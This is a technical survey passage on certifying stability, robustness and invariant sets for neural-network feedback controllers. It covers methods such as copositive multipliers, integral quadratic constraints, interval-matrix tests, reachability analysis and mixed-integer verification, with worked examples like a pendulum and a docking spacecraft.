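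Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Ebihara and colleagues therefore search only for sums S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has nonnegative entries. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows has this form, so the restriction excludes no copositive matrices when there are two neurons. S never helps in a stability test, because its inequality holds for all vectors, whether or not a ReLU produced them, and removing it only makes the LMI easier to satisfy. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) uses nonnegative matrices directly and notes that they cover the memoryless Zames-Falb constraints.

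Ebihara and colleagues tested a recurrent network with six neurons, varying two of its weights. Adding copositive multipliers to Zames-Falb and full-block multipliers enlarged the set of weights for which they could prove stability. They also tried a small-gain test that measures the linear part's gain only over nonnegative signals, since ReLU outputs are never negative. For one pair of weights, this simple test proved stability but the combination of Zames-Falb and full-block multipliers did not.

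*Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2023) improves two classical criteria for continuous-time loops. Its circle criterion keeps a quadratic V but replaces the diagonal matrix of sector weights with a full matrix, and adds the products wᵢwⱼ. Its Popov criterion also adds squared ReLU terms to V. The inequality then contains products of unknown matrices, so the authors fix some of the unknowns to turn it back into an LMI. *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and colleagues, 2024) gives discrete-time versions.

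The later work on magnitude nonlinearities expresses ReLU as (v + |v|)/2. The same approach covers leaky ReLU, which is also a combination of v and |v|. Richardson and colleagues tested their criteria on several examples, including a recurrent network with 100 neurons and 100 states.

### Constraints across time

With one neuron and no memory, the ReLU constraints prove no more than the sector constraint. The squares w² and (w − v)² are nonnegative for any numbers, so only w(w − v) = 0 carries information. Products across time steps can make a large difference, as in the loop

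v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1))

Zames-Falb multipliers certified this loop up to α = 0.911, and it becomes unstable with a linear gain above 1.087. In November 2025 Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested it with dynamic IQCs (constraints with memory) for a single ReLU. At four successive filter lengths, they certified α up to 0.650, 1.455, 169.7 and 221.2.

The ReLU loop is stable for every α ≥ 0. Values of α up to 0.25 are within the range that the sector test certifies. For larger α, a positive v makes the next v negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, and v stays negative and soon halves at every step. A linear feedback would also act on negative values of v, pushing the signal back up and sustaining the oscillation.

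In March 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended these IQCs to several ReLU neurons. The filter stores the last N values of every neuron's input and output. The constraint is a hard IQC and includes products of values from different neurons at different times.

They tested it on a recurrent network with two neurons and four state variables. A disturbance enters at each neuron's input, and the table gives upper bounds on the L2 gain from these disturbances to the first neuron's output. The rows for stacked steps use an earlier method, which treats N + 1 consecutive steps as one large step and applies constraints without memory to it.

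| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic IQCs | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, stacked steps | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope only, dynamic IQCs | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope only, stacked steps | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The true gain is at least 1, because a unit pulse at the first neuron's input produces a unit pulse at its output, after which both neurons' inputs are negative and both outputs stay at zero. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14 per cent too high. No filter can bring the slope-only bound much below 1.698, because replacing both ReLUs with w = v gives a linear loop whose gain is about 1.698.

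This is a very small example, and the paper has no larger one. The computation with the longest filter took 1.3 seconds. If the car-steering loop, which has four plant states, used a ReLU controller with 64 neurons and the same filter, P would have 388 rows and about 75,000 unknown entries.

### The complete set of constraints

ReLU satisfies some quadratic inequalities that do not follow from products of its nonnegative terms. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a *complete* set, which contains exactly the quadratic constraints on v and w that ReLU satisfies for every input.

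Each neuron is either on, with v ≥ 0 and w = v, or off, with v ≤ 0 and w = 0. A network of n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ on-off patterns, the same ones a solver has to search in a mixed-integer encoding of ReLU. Within a pattern, v and w are linear functions of the absolute values |v|, so the constraint becomes a quadratic inequality in the nonnegative vector |v|. The inequality holds throughout the pattern exactly when its matrix is copositive. The complete set therefore requires 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, one for each pattern.

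With two or more neurons, only ReLU and its mirror image min(0, v) satisfy every constraint in the set. No quadratic constraint can distinguish them, because changing the signs of both v and w leaves every product unchanged.

In an example with four neurons and four states, a factor α scales the ReLU outputs. The product constraints certify stability for α below 0.699, and the complete set certifies it up to about 1.10. Computing 20 gain bounds took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the product constraints, but the computation required for the complete set grows much faster with the number of neurons.

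Biases limit the use of these constraints. If w is positive at the equilibrium, its deviation from equilibrium can be negative, so the products of deviations may be negative too. Incremental constraints avoid this problem because they compare two arbitrary inputs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derive the complete set of these, which requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions, and find a new constraint that links the changes in two neurons:

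(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0

This coupling is valid, unlike the false one in the early version of LipSDP. If Δw₁ and Δw₂ have opposite signs, so do Δv₁ and Δv₂. The slope limits then make Δw₁Δw₂ at least Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². For a network with three neurons, the new constraint alone did not improve LipSDP's Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, but the complete incremental set lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among 10 million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the bound is essentially exact.

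### Why the stability test is still not exact

A complete set of constraints determines only whether some quadratic V decreases at every step. Suppose such a V exists for a ReLU loop without biases and, for simplicity, that each input v corresponds to exactly one state x. The decrease V(x) − V(x⁺) is then a quadratic function of v and w that is nonnegative for every ReLU pair. It therefore belongs to the complete set, and subtracting a small margin from it gives a constraint that solves the LMI. A slightly longer argument covers the other cases.

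A stable ReLU loop may have no quadratic Lyapunov function, however. An example with one state and two neurons is

x⁺ = −2 max(0, x) + 0.25 max(0, −x)

From 1, the state goes to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25. It halves every two steps, so the loop converges from every starting state. But with one state variable, every quadratic V is a multiple of x², which rises fourfold in the first step. The LMI therefore has no solution even with the complete set of constraints.

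Comparing V over two steps solves the problem here, because x² falls to a quarter of its value over those steps. The complete set for two neurons at two time steps has 16 copositivity conditions on 4 × 4 matrices, and it certifies the loop. In theory, a long enough window works for every asymptotically stable ReLU loop without biases, since after enough steps every nonzero state ends up closer to zero than it started.

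The number of conditions doubles with each neuron, counted once per time step, so the complete set is as impractical for 64 neurons as full-block multipliers are. When this count exceeds four, the S + N form also leaves out some copositive matrices, so the computation can fail even when a suitable constraint exists.

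## Nonlinear and uncertain plants

The tests so far assume a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu with exactly known matrices. The pendulum does not have this form because of sin θ and the motor limit, and engineers know the masses, delays and vibrations of most physical plants only roughly. The remedy, as with the neurons, is to keep the linear part exact, move everything else into a separate block, and describe that block with inequalities.

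### Splitting the plant

With a block Δ, the plant becomes

x⁺ = Ax + B₁q + B₂u

p = Cx + D₁q + D₂u

q = Δ(p)

The signal p enters the block and q leaves it. Δ may be a single known function, such as θ − sin θ, or any member of a set, such as all actuators with a gain within 10 per cent of the nominal value. It may have memory, but its output cannot depend on future inputs. The analysis replaces Δ with an IQC that p and q satisfy, and a solution of the LMI then applies to every Δ that satisfies the IQC.

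Yin and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is at zero and that Δ(0) = 0, so the uncertainty cannot move the equilibrium. For the upright pendulum, an unknown mass meets this condition but a constant sideways wind does not. A block with memory must also start at rest.

The table gives a constraint for each of four common blocks. These constraints are all hard IQCs, so the sums are nonnegative after any number of steps.

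| Block | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Saturation at ±u_max, for inputs up to ±ū | (q − αp)(p − q) ≥ 0 at every step, with α = u_max/ū |
| Unmodeled dynamics with L2 gain at most γ | Σ (γ²p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0 |
| Delay of up to d steps, with q(k) = p(k−d) − p(k) for a delay of d | Σ (d²(p(k) − p(k−1))² − q(k)²) ≥ 0 |
| Function with slopes between μ and ν | Σ (q(k) − μp(k))(s(k) − s(k−1)) ≥ 0, with s = νp − q |

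The saturation constraint is a local sector constraint that assumes ū ≥ u_max. If the network's commanded torque is at most twice the available torque, the motor delivers at least half of any command, so α = 0.5.

The constraint on unmodeled dynamics limits only the size of q. It covers any vibration, lag or gain error within that limit, including the 10 per cent actuator error in the car-steering test. If Δ is also linear and does not change over time, the constraint still holds after the same filter is applied to both p and q, so the SDP can search over more multipliers. Some engineers instead specify a *disk margin*, a set of simultaneous gain and phase errors that the loop must tolerate. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) enforce one during training in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*.

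For a delay, the table bounds the difference q between the delayed and current signals, which is small when p changes slowly. It would be simpler to require only that the delayed signal have no more energy than p, but −p also satisfies that constraint, so the control action could have the wrong sign. Apart from its sign, q is the sum of the last d changes in p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most d times the sum of their squares. Each change appears in at most d such sums, so the total energy of q is at most d² times the energy of the changes. The filter has to store p(k−1) to compute these changes.

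The last constraint is the off-by-one constraint used earlier for neurons. Other Zames-Falb multipliers apply to such a block in the same way.

### An uncertain actuator and one neuron

The loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) converges from every state with |x| < 5.0. Suppose the actuator adds an error q with an L2 gain of at most 0.1 from the commanded action. With w = tanh(x), the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − w + q, and the test requires

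V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2λ(w − αx)(x − w) + τ(0.01w² − q²) < 0

for all nonzero (x, w, q), with a new weight τ ≥ 0. Because the constraint on q is a hard IQC, V never exceeds its starting value and x stays in the range where the local sector holds.

The test passes for every interval up to |x| < 4.5. No larger interval is possible, because the allowed errors include q = 0.1w, a constant loss of 10 per cent of the action. With that error, the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.9 tanh(x), which has a fixed point at 4.5.

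### The robust region of attraction

The *robust region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the loop converges for every Δ in the set. Yin and colleagues estimate it with an extended state ζ that stacks the plant state x and the filter state ψ. With V(ζ) = ζ'Pζ, their theorem requires

V(ζ⁺) − V(ζ) + (sector terms for the neurons) + r'Mr < 0

for all nonzero (ζ, w, q), where r is the filter's output and M defines the IQC for Δ. M can be an unknown of the SDP too, if LMIs describe the allowed choices.

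The proof uses the same induction as the local test. While ζ stays in the ellipsoid ζ'Pζ ≤ 1, the sector terms are nonnegative, and adding up the inequality from step 0 to step N gives

V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε Σ |ζ(k)|²

for some ε > 0, because the sum of the terms r'Mr is also nonnegative. So ζ never leaves the ellipsoid, and it tends to zero.

As with the Zames-Falb filters, ψ starts at zero, so the certified starting states are the slice of the ellipsoid at ψ = 0. This slice is the set of x with x'Pₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the top left block of P.

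The state x can later leave the slice, but it stays within the ellipsoid's projection onto the plant states, which is often larger. For P = [1, −0.6; −0.6, 1], the slice is |x| ≤ 1, but the ellipsoid also contains the point x = 1.25, ψ = 0.75. The box for the neurons' inputs must therefore hold for every x in the projection. Yin and colleagues ensure this by using the full matrix P in the box conditions and adding zeros to each row of W₁ for the filter states.

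### The pendulum in full

The pendulum's equation of motion is

ml² d²θ/dt² = mgl sin θ − μ dθ/dt + sat(u)

with the mass, length and torque limit given earlier and a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. Yin and colleagues trained the 64-neuron tanh controller by policy gradient, which adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. During training, the torque was a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. Afterwards they removed the randomness and used the output itself, so the certificate applies to this deterministic controller.

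Replacing sin θ with θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ, isolates the nonlinearity. If |θ| ≤ 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees, q lies between 0 and 0.087θ, and its slope lies between 0 and 0.2548. The coefficient 0.087 is 1 − sin(0.73)/0.73, and the slope limit 0.2548 is 1 − cos(0.73), both rounded. A sector constraint and an off-by-one constraint describe the map from θ to q.

The neurons have only local sector constraints, with first-layer inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval bounds then give the largest torque ū that the network can output, and the saturation lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1]. The off-by-one constraint adds one filter state, so the ellipsoid is three-dimensional and the certified region is a two-dimensional slice of it.

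The proof assumes ranges for the first-layer inputs and for the angle. The box conditions in the SDP enforce the input ranges but not the angle range, which Yin and colleagues check afterwards using the computed ellipsoid. The largest angle in the full ellipsoid is the square root of the first diagonal entry of P⁻¹. This angle must be at most 0.73. The check has to cover the full ellipsoid because a trajectory can leave the slice. If the check fails, the sector limits may be false for some states in the ellipsoid and the proof is invalid. The engineer can then assume a wider range and solve again, or add the angle as a row of the box so that the SDP enforces the limit.

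Also, no certificate based on the assumed range can cover a pendulum released from more than 42 degrees, although the motor is strong enough to raise it from about 72 degrees. A wider range would need wider sectors for q, which make the LMI harder to satisfy.

### Interval matrices

Sometimes engineers know only that each entry of A and B lies between two limits. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, certify neural controllers for such plants. They rewrite the LMI so that A and B enter linearly. If the same P and weights λ satisfy the LMI at every combination of the limits, then they satisfy it for every allowed A and B. Since the same V decreases for every allowed plant, the certificate holds even if the entries change from step to step.

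With n states and m inputs, there are up to 2^(n(n + m)) corners, which is 64 for the pendulum. To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu derive three relaxed LMIs. In effect, each uncertain entry becomes a small block q = δp with a limit on |δ|. They prove that if one of the three LMIs has a solution, the other two do as well, so in practice they differ only in computation time.

They tested the method on Yin and colleagues' pendulum controller for pendulum lengths between 0.49 and 0.51 m. The certified region had an area of 1.561 with the corner test and 1.560 with the relaxed tests. The corner test took 3.0 seconds and the fastest relaxed test 0.5 seconds. The certificate applies to a different plant from Yin and colleagues' certificate, which covers the sin θ term. The model here is linearized and omits that term, and its stated friction coefficient is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

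The computation times differ much more on a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers whose coefficients are uncertain by 5 per cent. The controllers are tanh networks that imitate model predictive control.

| Carts | States | Corner test: time | Corner test: volume | Fastest relaxed test: time | Fastest relaxed test: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.10 s | 0.531 |
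| 2 | 4 | 2.2 s | 288.9 | 0.14 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673 s | 2,051 | 0.17 s | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | – | 0.32 s | 22,473 |

The relaxation loses less than 1 per cent of the volume wherever a comparison is possible. Even the corner test is somewhat conservative, because intervals do not capture relationships between entries. For example, lengthening the pendulum lowers g/l, μ/(ml²) and 1/(ml²) together, but the intervals also allow one of these to be high while the others are low.

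### Staying close to a reference model

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds the difference between the real loop and a trusted linear reference model that starts from the same state. This shows how closely the state follows a desired path, whereas a region of attraction shows only where it ends up. One bound limits the energy of the difference and another limits its peak, both relative to the size of the command and the reference state. With the peak bound, an engineer can draw an envelope around the reference trajectory that the real system should not leave.

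The method divides the controller's error into two parts. The first is the training error, the difference between the outputs of the network and the ideal controller at the reference state. The second is the change in the network's output between the reference state and the actual state. By the mean value theorem, this change equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by their difference. This gives a linear system with a varying matrix, and integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) describe the rest.

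Their first example is a robot arm with a controller of 13 tanh neurons:

dω/dt = −10 sin θ − 2ω + τ

Here τ is the control torque. For angles up to 90 degrees, θ − sin θ lies in the sector [0, 0.364]. Zenati and Aouf assume the nonlinear part of the training error lies in the sector [−0.2, 0.2]. They report that the angle's deviation from the reference, measured as the square root of its energy, is less than 0.04009 times the combined size of the command and the reference angle.

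This bound is inconsistent with the other numbers in the paper. They imply that near rest the network's torque is 11.21θ when the command is zero. This exceeds the restoring term −10θ in magnitude, so the linearized arm would be unstable and no finite bound could hold. At least one of the published values must be wrong, so the 4 per cent figure is not reliable evidence for the method.

The second example is a lander with several outputs, strong nonlinearities and aerodynamic forces from the Mars Climate Database. Because the network learned from nonlinear dynamics, Zenati and Aouf had to construct a reference model themselves. Their bounds also depend on that model, because a poor one makes the deviation large even if the controller works well.

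### Comparing any two trajectories

*Incremental stability* means that any two trajectories with the same inputs approach each other, so a proof of it holds even if biases or uncertainty shift the equilibrium. All constraints then apply to differences between two signals. For θ − sin θ with |θ| ≤ 0.73, this requires the slope range [0, 0.2548] instead of the narrower sector [0, 0.087].

An incrementally stable loop does not necessarily converge to a point. In the counterexample of Wang and colleagues, the state follows x⁺ = 0.7x + b at even steps and x⁺ = 0.6x + b at odd steps. The distance between any two trajectories falls to 42 per cent of its value every two steps. But when b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If one trajectory converges to a point, all the others converge to it too. This happens when the biases are zero and Δ(0) = 0, because the state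 can then stay at zero.

Their split of the full LMI into a plant inequality and a network inequality, with three shared matrices, also allows an uncertain block. The constraints on Δ and their weights appear only in the plant inequality. The split itself loses nothing, since the pair has a solution exactly when the full LMI does. To save computation, however, the method does not solve for all the unknowns together:

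1. Starting from a guess for the first shared matrix, a fast Lipschitz method finds the weights for every layer but the last.
2. With these fixed, a small SDP finds P, the weights for Δ and the last layer, and the other two shared matrices.
3. If this fails, another SDP improves the first shared matrix. If there is still no certificate, the process repeats.

After at most ten rounds in their tests, the answer is either "certified" or "unknown". An answer of "unknown" does not mean that the full LMI has no solution.

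Wang and colleagues compared upper bounds on the *incremental L2 gain*, the largest ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between the disturbances that produced them. The table gives the best bounds for a synthetic five-state plant with an uncertain block and a neural network with 50 neurons per layer.

| Test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
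| Full LMI | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Split LMI | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | 10.29 |

The largest network has 250,000 neurons, and the tests ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. At that size, the Lipschitz method that solves one SDP per layer exceeded the one-hour limit, but faster methods that use formulas finished within it. Detailed timings cover only networks of 20 to 120 layers with 20 neurons per layer, where the split test took about as long as the small-gain test. These timings are for a single trial value of the gain, so searching for the best bound takes longer.

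In a more realistic example, a 12 kg spacecraft docks with another. A linear controller stabilizes it, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. Each thruster's gain may be wrong by up to 5 per cent. The bound on the gain from thrust disturbances to the state was 1.15 with the full LMI, 1.23 with the split LMI and 1.79 with the small-gain test. The linear controller is essential because this test, like the basic global one, must also hold for a network whose output is always zero.

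### Learning the constraint from data

In the tests above, the engineer chooses the type of constraint before running the SDP. *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the multiplier during training, and applies this method to an *observer*, an algorithm that estimates the full state from partial measurements. The plant is x⁺ = f(x) + g(x), where f is known and g is not. The observer uses a network φ in place of g and corrects its estimate with each measurement.

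Before training, the method solves an SDP for each of 12 convergence rates. Each solution contains a matrix P, a correction gain and a multiplier that φ must satisfy. Any weighted average of the solutions is also valid, because at a fixed rate the LMI is linear in the unknowns. Training adjusts the averaging weights and the network together. The network's architecture ensures that it satisfies the current multiplier for all parameter values, so the certificate holds throughout training without solving more SDPs.

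In their example, g has a slope between −0.7 and −0.6 in one direction. A Lipschitz constraint compatible with the certificate keeps φ's slope between −0.155 and 0.155, so φ cannot imitate g. A general multiplier can allow a steep negative slope in that direction without allowing an equally steep positive one. Using one reduced the mean squared error in predicting g from 0.075 to about 10⁻⁷, and with measurement noise the observer's final error fell from 0.052 to 0.0019. However, the guaranteed convergence is slow. The learned certificate ensures only that V is multiplied by at most 0.994 at each step, so the bound on the distance between two estimates takes about 230 steps to halve.

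The learned constraint describes the network φ, and the unknown part g need not satisfy it. The certificate proves that any two estimates driven by the same measurements approach each other. The estimation error then shrinks to a level that depends on the largest difference between g and φ along the plant's trajectory, but the certificate does not bound that difference. To use a learned constraint for Δ in the robust theorem, Δ would have to satisfy it for every possible signal. A finite set of measurements can refute such a constraint, but proving it requires further assumptions about the plant.

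## Invariant sets and reachable sets

The robust test cannot cover a constant sideways wind on the pendulum, because the wind moves the equilibrium. If the wind keeps changing, the loop may never come to rest, so an engineer cannot prove that the state converges to a point. The engineer can still prove that the state stays within limits by finding a set of states that the loop maps into itself.

Write the loop as x⁺ = F(x, d), where the disturbance d can take any value in a known set at each step. The method uses three definitions:

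- The *one-step image* of a set S contains every next state F(x, d) for x in S and every allowed d.
- The *preimage* of S contains every state from which the next state is in S for every allowed d.
- S is *robustly invariant* if its image lies inside S. Equivalently, S lies inside its own preimage.

Checking one step is enough, by the same induction over time steps as in the local test. Taking the image of a set N times gives its *reachable set* after N steps.

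Invariance alone does not prove convergence, but a sequence of nested sets can. Suppose each set in the sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … contains the next, and the closed-loop dynamics map each set into the next. A trajectory that starts in S₀ is then in Sₖ after k steps. If the sets shrink to the equilibrium, the trajectory converges to it. If they shrink only to some larger set, the loop is *ultimately bounded*, meaning every trajectory from S₀ enters the same bounded set after finitely many steps and stays there. The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function are nested sets that shrink to the equilibrium.

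### A loop that settles near zero

Adding a disturbance to the earlier one-neuron loop gives

x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1

The slope of 1.2x − tanh(x) is 0.2 + tanh²(x), which is always positive, so the largest next state comes from the largest x and the largest d. The image of the interval from −r to r therefore has half-width 1.2r − tanh(r) + 0.1. The interval is invariant if this is at most r, or

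tanh(r) − 0.2r ≥ 0.1

This holds for r between about 0.126 and about 4.5. Starting from r = 4, the first three images have half-widths of 3.90, 3.78 and 3.64. The half-width falls to 1.00 after 11 steps and 0.127 after 16, and approaches 0.126. The state therefore settles to within about 0.126 of zero. No smaller bound is possible, because under a constant disturbance d = 0.1 the state converges to about 0.126.

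The preimage of a set contains every state that lands in the set one step later. The preimage of the interval from −1 to 1 is roughly the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. The preimage of an invariant set is also invariant, and taking preimages repeatedly in this example gives intervals whose half-width approaches 4.5.

A different controller could hardly enlarge this range. If |u| ≤ 1, the best action at a state x > 1 is u = −1, and the worst disturbance then makes the next state 1.2x − 0.9, which exceeds x for every x > 4.5. The *maximal controlled invariant set* consists of all states from which permitted actions can always keep the loop within its limits. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this set from inside and outside for plants whose model includes a neural network.

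### How interval arithmetic loses the controller

The exact image becomes hard to compute as the number of states and neurons grows, so most methods compute a larger set that contains it. If this larger set lies inside S, the image does too.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. For x between −1 and 1, the term 1.2x lies within ±1.2 and tanh(x) within ±0.76, so interval arithmetic returns ±1.96 for 1.2x − tanh(x). The true image, without the disturbance, is ±0.44. The bound is loose because reaching 1.96 would require x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the second, although both terms share the same x. Like the small-gain test, the method loses the sign of the control action. For x between −r and r, its bound is 1.2r + tanh(r), which exceeds r for every r > 0, so it can never prove that an interval is invariant.

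Splitting the interval into ten equal pieces tightens the interval-arithmetic bound to ±0.54, or ±0.64 with the disturbance, so the interval passes the invariance check. But splitting each axis into ten pieces would require a million boxes for a plant with six states.

Keeping the dependence on x is usually better. Between −1 and 1, tanh(x) stays within 0.082 of the line 0.762x, so 1.2x − tanh(x) stays within 0.082 of 0.438x. This gives ±0.52 without splitting. CROWN, a program for bounding the outputs of neural networks, computes linear bounds like these for a whole network. For linear plants, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) proves that boxes computed by accounting for the interaction between plant and controller lie inside the boxes from a looser calculation.

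### Invariant boxes and polytopes

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) therefore bounds the rate of change dxᵢ/dt on the two faces where xᵢ is at its lower or upper limit. If, for every i, the rate is never negative on the lower face and never positive on the upper face, no trajectory can leave the box. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the test needs 2n bounds.

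For dx/dt = 0.2x − tanh(x) + d, the faces of the interval from −1 to 1 are the points −1 and 1. At x = 1 the rate is at most 0.2 − 0.76 + 0.1 = −0.46, so the state moves inwards. Even simple interval arithmetic can show this, because x is fixed on each face.

The 2n bounds also define an *embedding system*, whose state is the lower and upper limits of the box. Each limit moves at the rate given by the bound for its face. If the first box passes the test, simulating the embedding system forwards produces nested invariant boxes that converge to a final box, which attracts every trajectory from the first one. Simulating backwards enlarges the box until the test fails. In a *monotone* system, raising the state or the disturbance never lowers a later state. *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (2020) proves that, for such systems, no smaller box inside the final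 one is invariant.

Many mechanical systems have no invariant box around the equilibrium. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example of a mass with position x₁, velocity x₂ and applied force u:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u

At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 of a box, the position is at its upper limit and still increasing, and no force can stop it immediately, so the state leaves the box. A tilted set avoids this problem. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the combinations y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂ satisfy dy₁/dt = −y₁ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂. Both shrink towards zero, so the parallelogram |y₁| ≤ ½, |y₂| ≤ ½ is invariant.

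Harapanahalli and colleagues used *parallelotopes*, the higher-dimensional version of parallelograms, for a pair of vehicles with eight states in total. A ReLU network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a simple linear rule with limited acceleration steers the follower. They took the parallelotopes' tilt from the linearized loop. Verifying the first set took 0.38 seconds, and a family of 93 nested sets took 40 seconds. The first set is small, with the leader's coordinates within 0.06 of equilibrium, while the obstacles the controller learned to avoid are centred 4 units away along each axis.

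A polytope can have more pairs of faces than the plant has states. Harapanahalli and Coogan introduce one coordinate yᵢ for each pair, which turns the polytope into a box in a higher-dimensional space. Most points in that space don't correspond to a real state. If y₃ = y₁ + y₂, for example, limits on y₁ and y₂ also limit y₃. The method uses such relations to narrow the intervals before it bounds the rates on each face. In tests where the controller and its polytope were trained together, the method handled systems with more than 50 states.

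In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) train an invertible neural network as a nonlinear change of coordinates, chosen so that a given box appears invariant in the new coordinates. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the image of the box after one control period lies inside the box. If the proof succeeds, mapping the box back to the original coordinates gives a curved invariant set for the original loop. The controller stays fixed throughout, as it would when a regulator certifies a vendor's product. The method found invariant sets for all 45 test systems, while the comparison method found none. However, Song and colleagues had adapted the comparison method from a problem in which the controller may change during the search.

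### Exact answers for ReLU controllers

For a ReLU controller and a linear plant, a *mixed-integer program* can compute the image's limits exactly. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input v lies between m < 0 and M > 0. With a variable β that must be 0 or 1, the constraints

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ Mβ, w ≤ v − m(1 − β)

force w = v if β = 1 and w = 0 if β = 0. The solver can then find the largest value of any linear function of the next state over a polytope S. One such problem per face of S decides whether S is invariant. If the answer is no, the solver also returns a state in S from which the loop leaves S, whereas a failed SDP leaves the question open. In the worst case the solver has to examine every on-off pattern of the neurons, but it can usually rule out many patterns at once.

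Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use this encoding to compare a network with a stable baseline controller. Their plant is a power converter with two states, current and voltage. The baseline is a robust form of model predictive control that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action. Its optimality conditions also fit the mixed-integer format, so one program can find the largest difference between the two controllers over all states the baseline can handle. For a network with two layers of 50 neurons, the largest difference was 0.073, which is within this tolerance. The loop with the network therefore behaves like the baseline loop with a tolerable disturbance, and converges to a small invariant set around the equilibrium. Inside that set, the controller switches from the network to a linear law, which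 brings the state to the equilibrium.

The comparison is conservative because it uses only a bound on the difference between the two controllers. In the disturbed example, −tanh(x) differs by at most 0.238 from the baseline −sat(x), which clips its input at ±1. Treating this difference as an extra disturbance raises the limit on d from 0.1 to 0.338. The intervals that pass then have half-widths from 0.42 to 3.3, compared with 0.126 to 4.5 for the direct calculation. The difference is almost zero near x = 0, but the comparison allows for 0.238 there too.

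Fabiani and Goulart's conditions, which use the same kind of error bound, have a similar weakness. Schwan and colleagues tested them on a simple two-state plant. An error below 0.167 was enough to prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the larger networks achieved it. Proving exponential convergence required an error below 0.001, which no network achieved. A second mixed-integer test, which checks that the baseline's cost falls at every step, proved asymptotic stability for most of the networks, including very small ones. The solution times in these experiments grew exponentially with the number of neurons, but do not depend directly on the number of states.

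### Reachable sets by semidefinite programming

Quadratic constraints can also bound an image. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses them to describe both the current set and the ReLU neurons. To bound the next state in a chosen direction a, an SDP finds the smallest number b for which the constraints imply a'x⁺ ≤ b. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope that contains the image, and the next step starts from that polytope. The constraints include a constant term, so they can represent biases and the linear inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v directly. Two extra ReLU layers represent the actuator limits.

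For a two-state plant whose controller has 15 neurons, Hu and colleagues used polytopes with eight faces, which required 48 SDPs over six steps. They proved that every trajectory from a small box reaches the square |x₁| ≤ 0.25, |x₂| ≤ 0.25 without breaking the limits on the state. The best directions for the faces are hard to choose in higher dimensions, so for a quadrotor with six states and 64 neurons they used ellipsoids, with one SDP for each of ten steps. The plant must be linear, although its matrices may change over time.

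Each step starts from a set that is already too large, so the excess can accumulate. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the SDP with a linear program, which scales better, and splits the starting set to recover some precision.

The table compares these methods.

| Method | Shape of the set | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
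| Embedding (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Box or parallelotope | One bound per face | 8 states, 200 neurons |
| Lifted embedding (Harapanahalli and Coogan) | Polytope | One bound per face | Over 50 states |
| Learned transformation (Song and colleagues) | Curved image of a box | Training, then verification of one step | 45 test systems |
| Comparison with a baseline (Schwan and colleagues) | Polytope | One binary variable per neuron | 2 states, 100 neurons |
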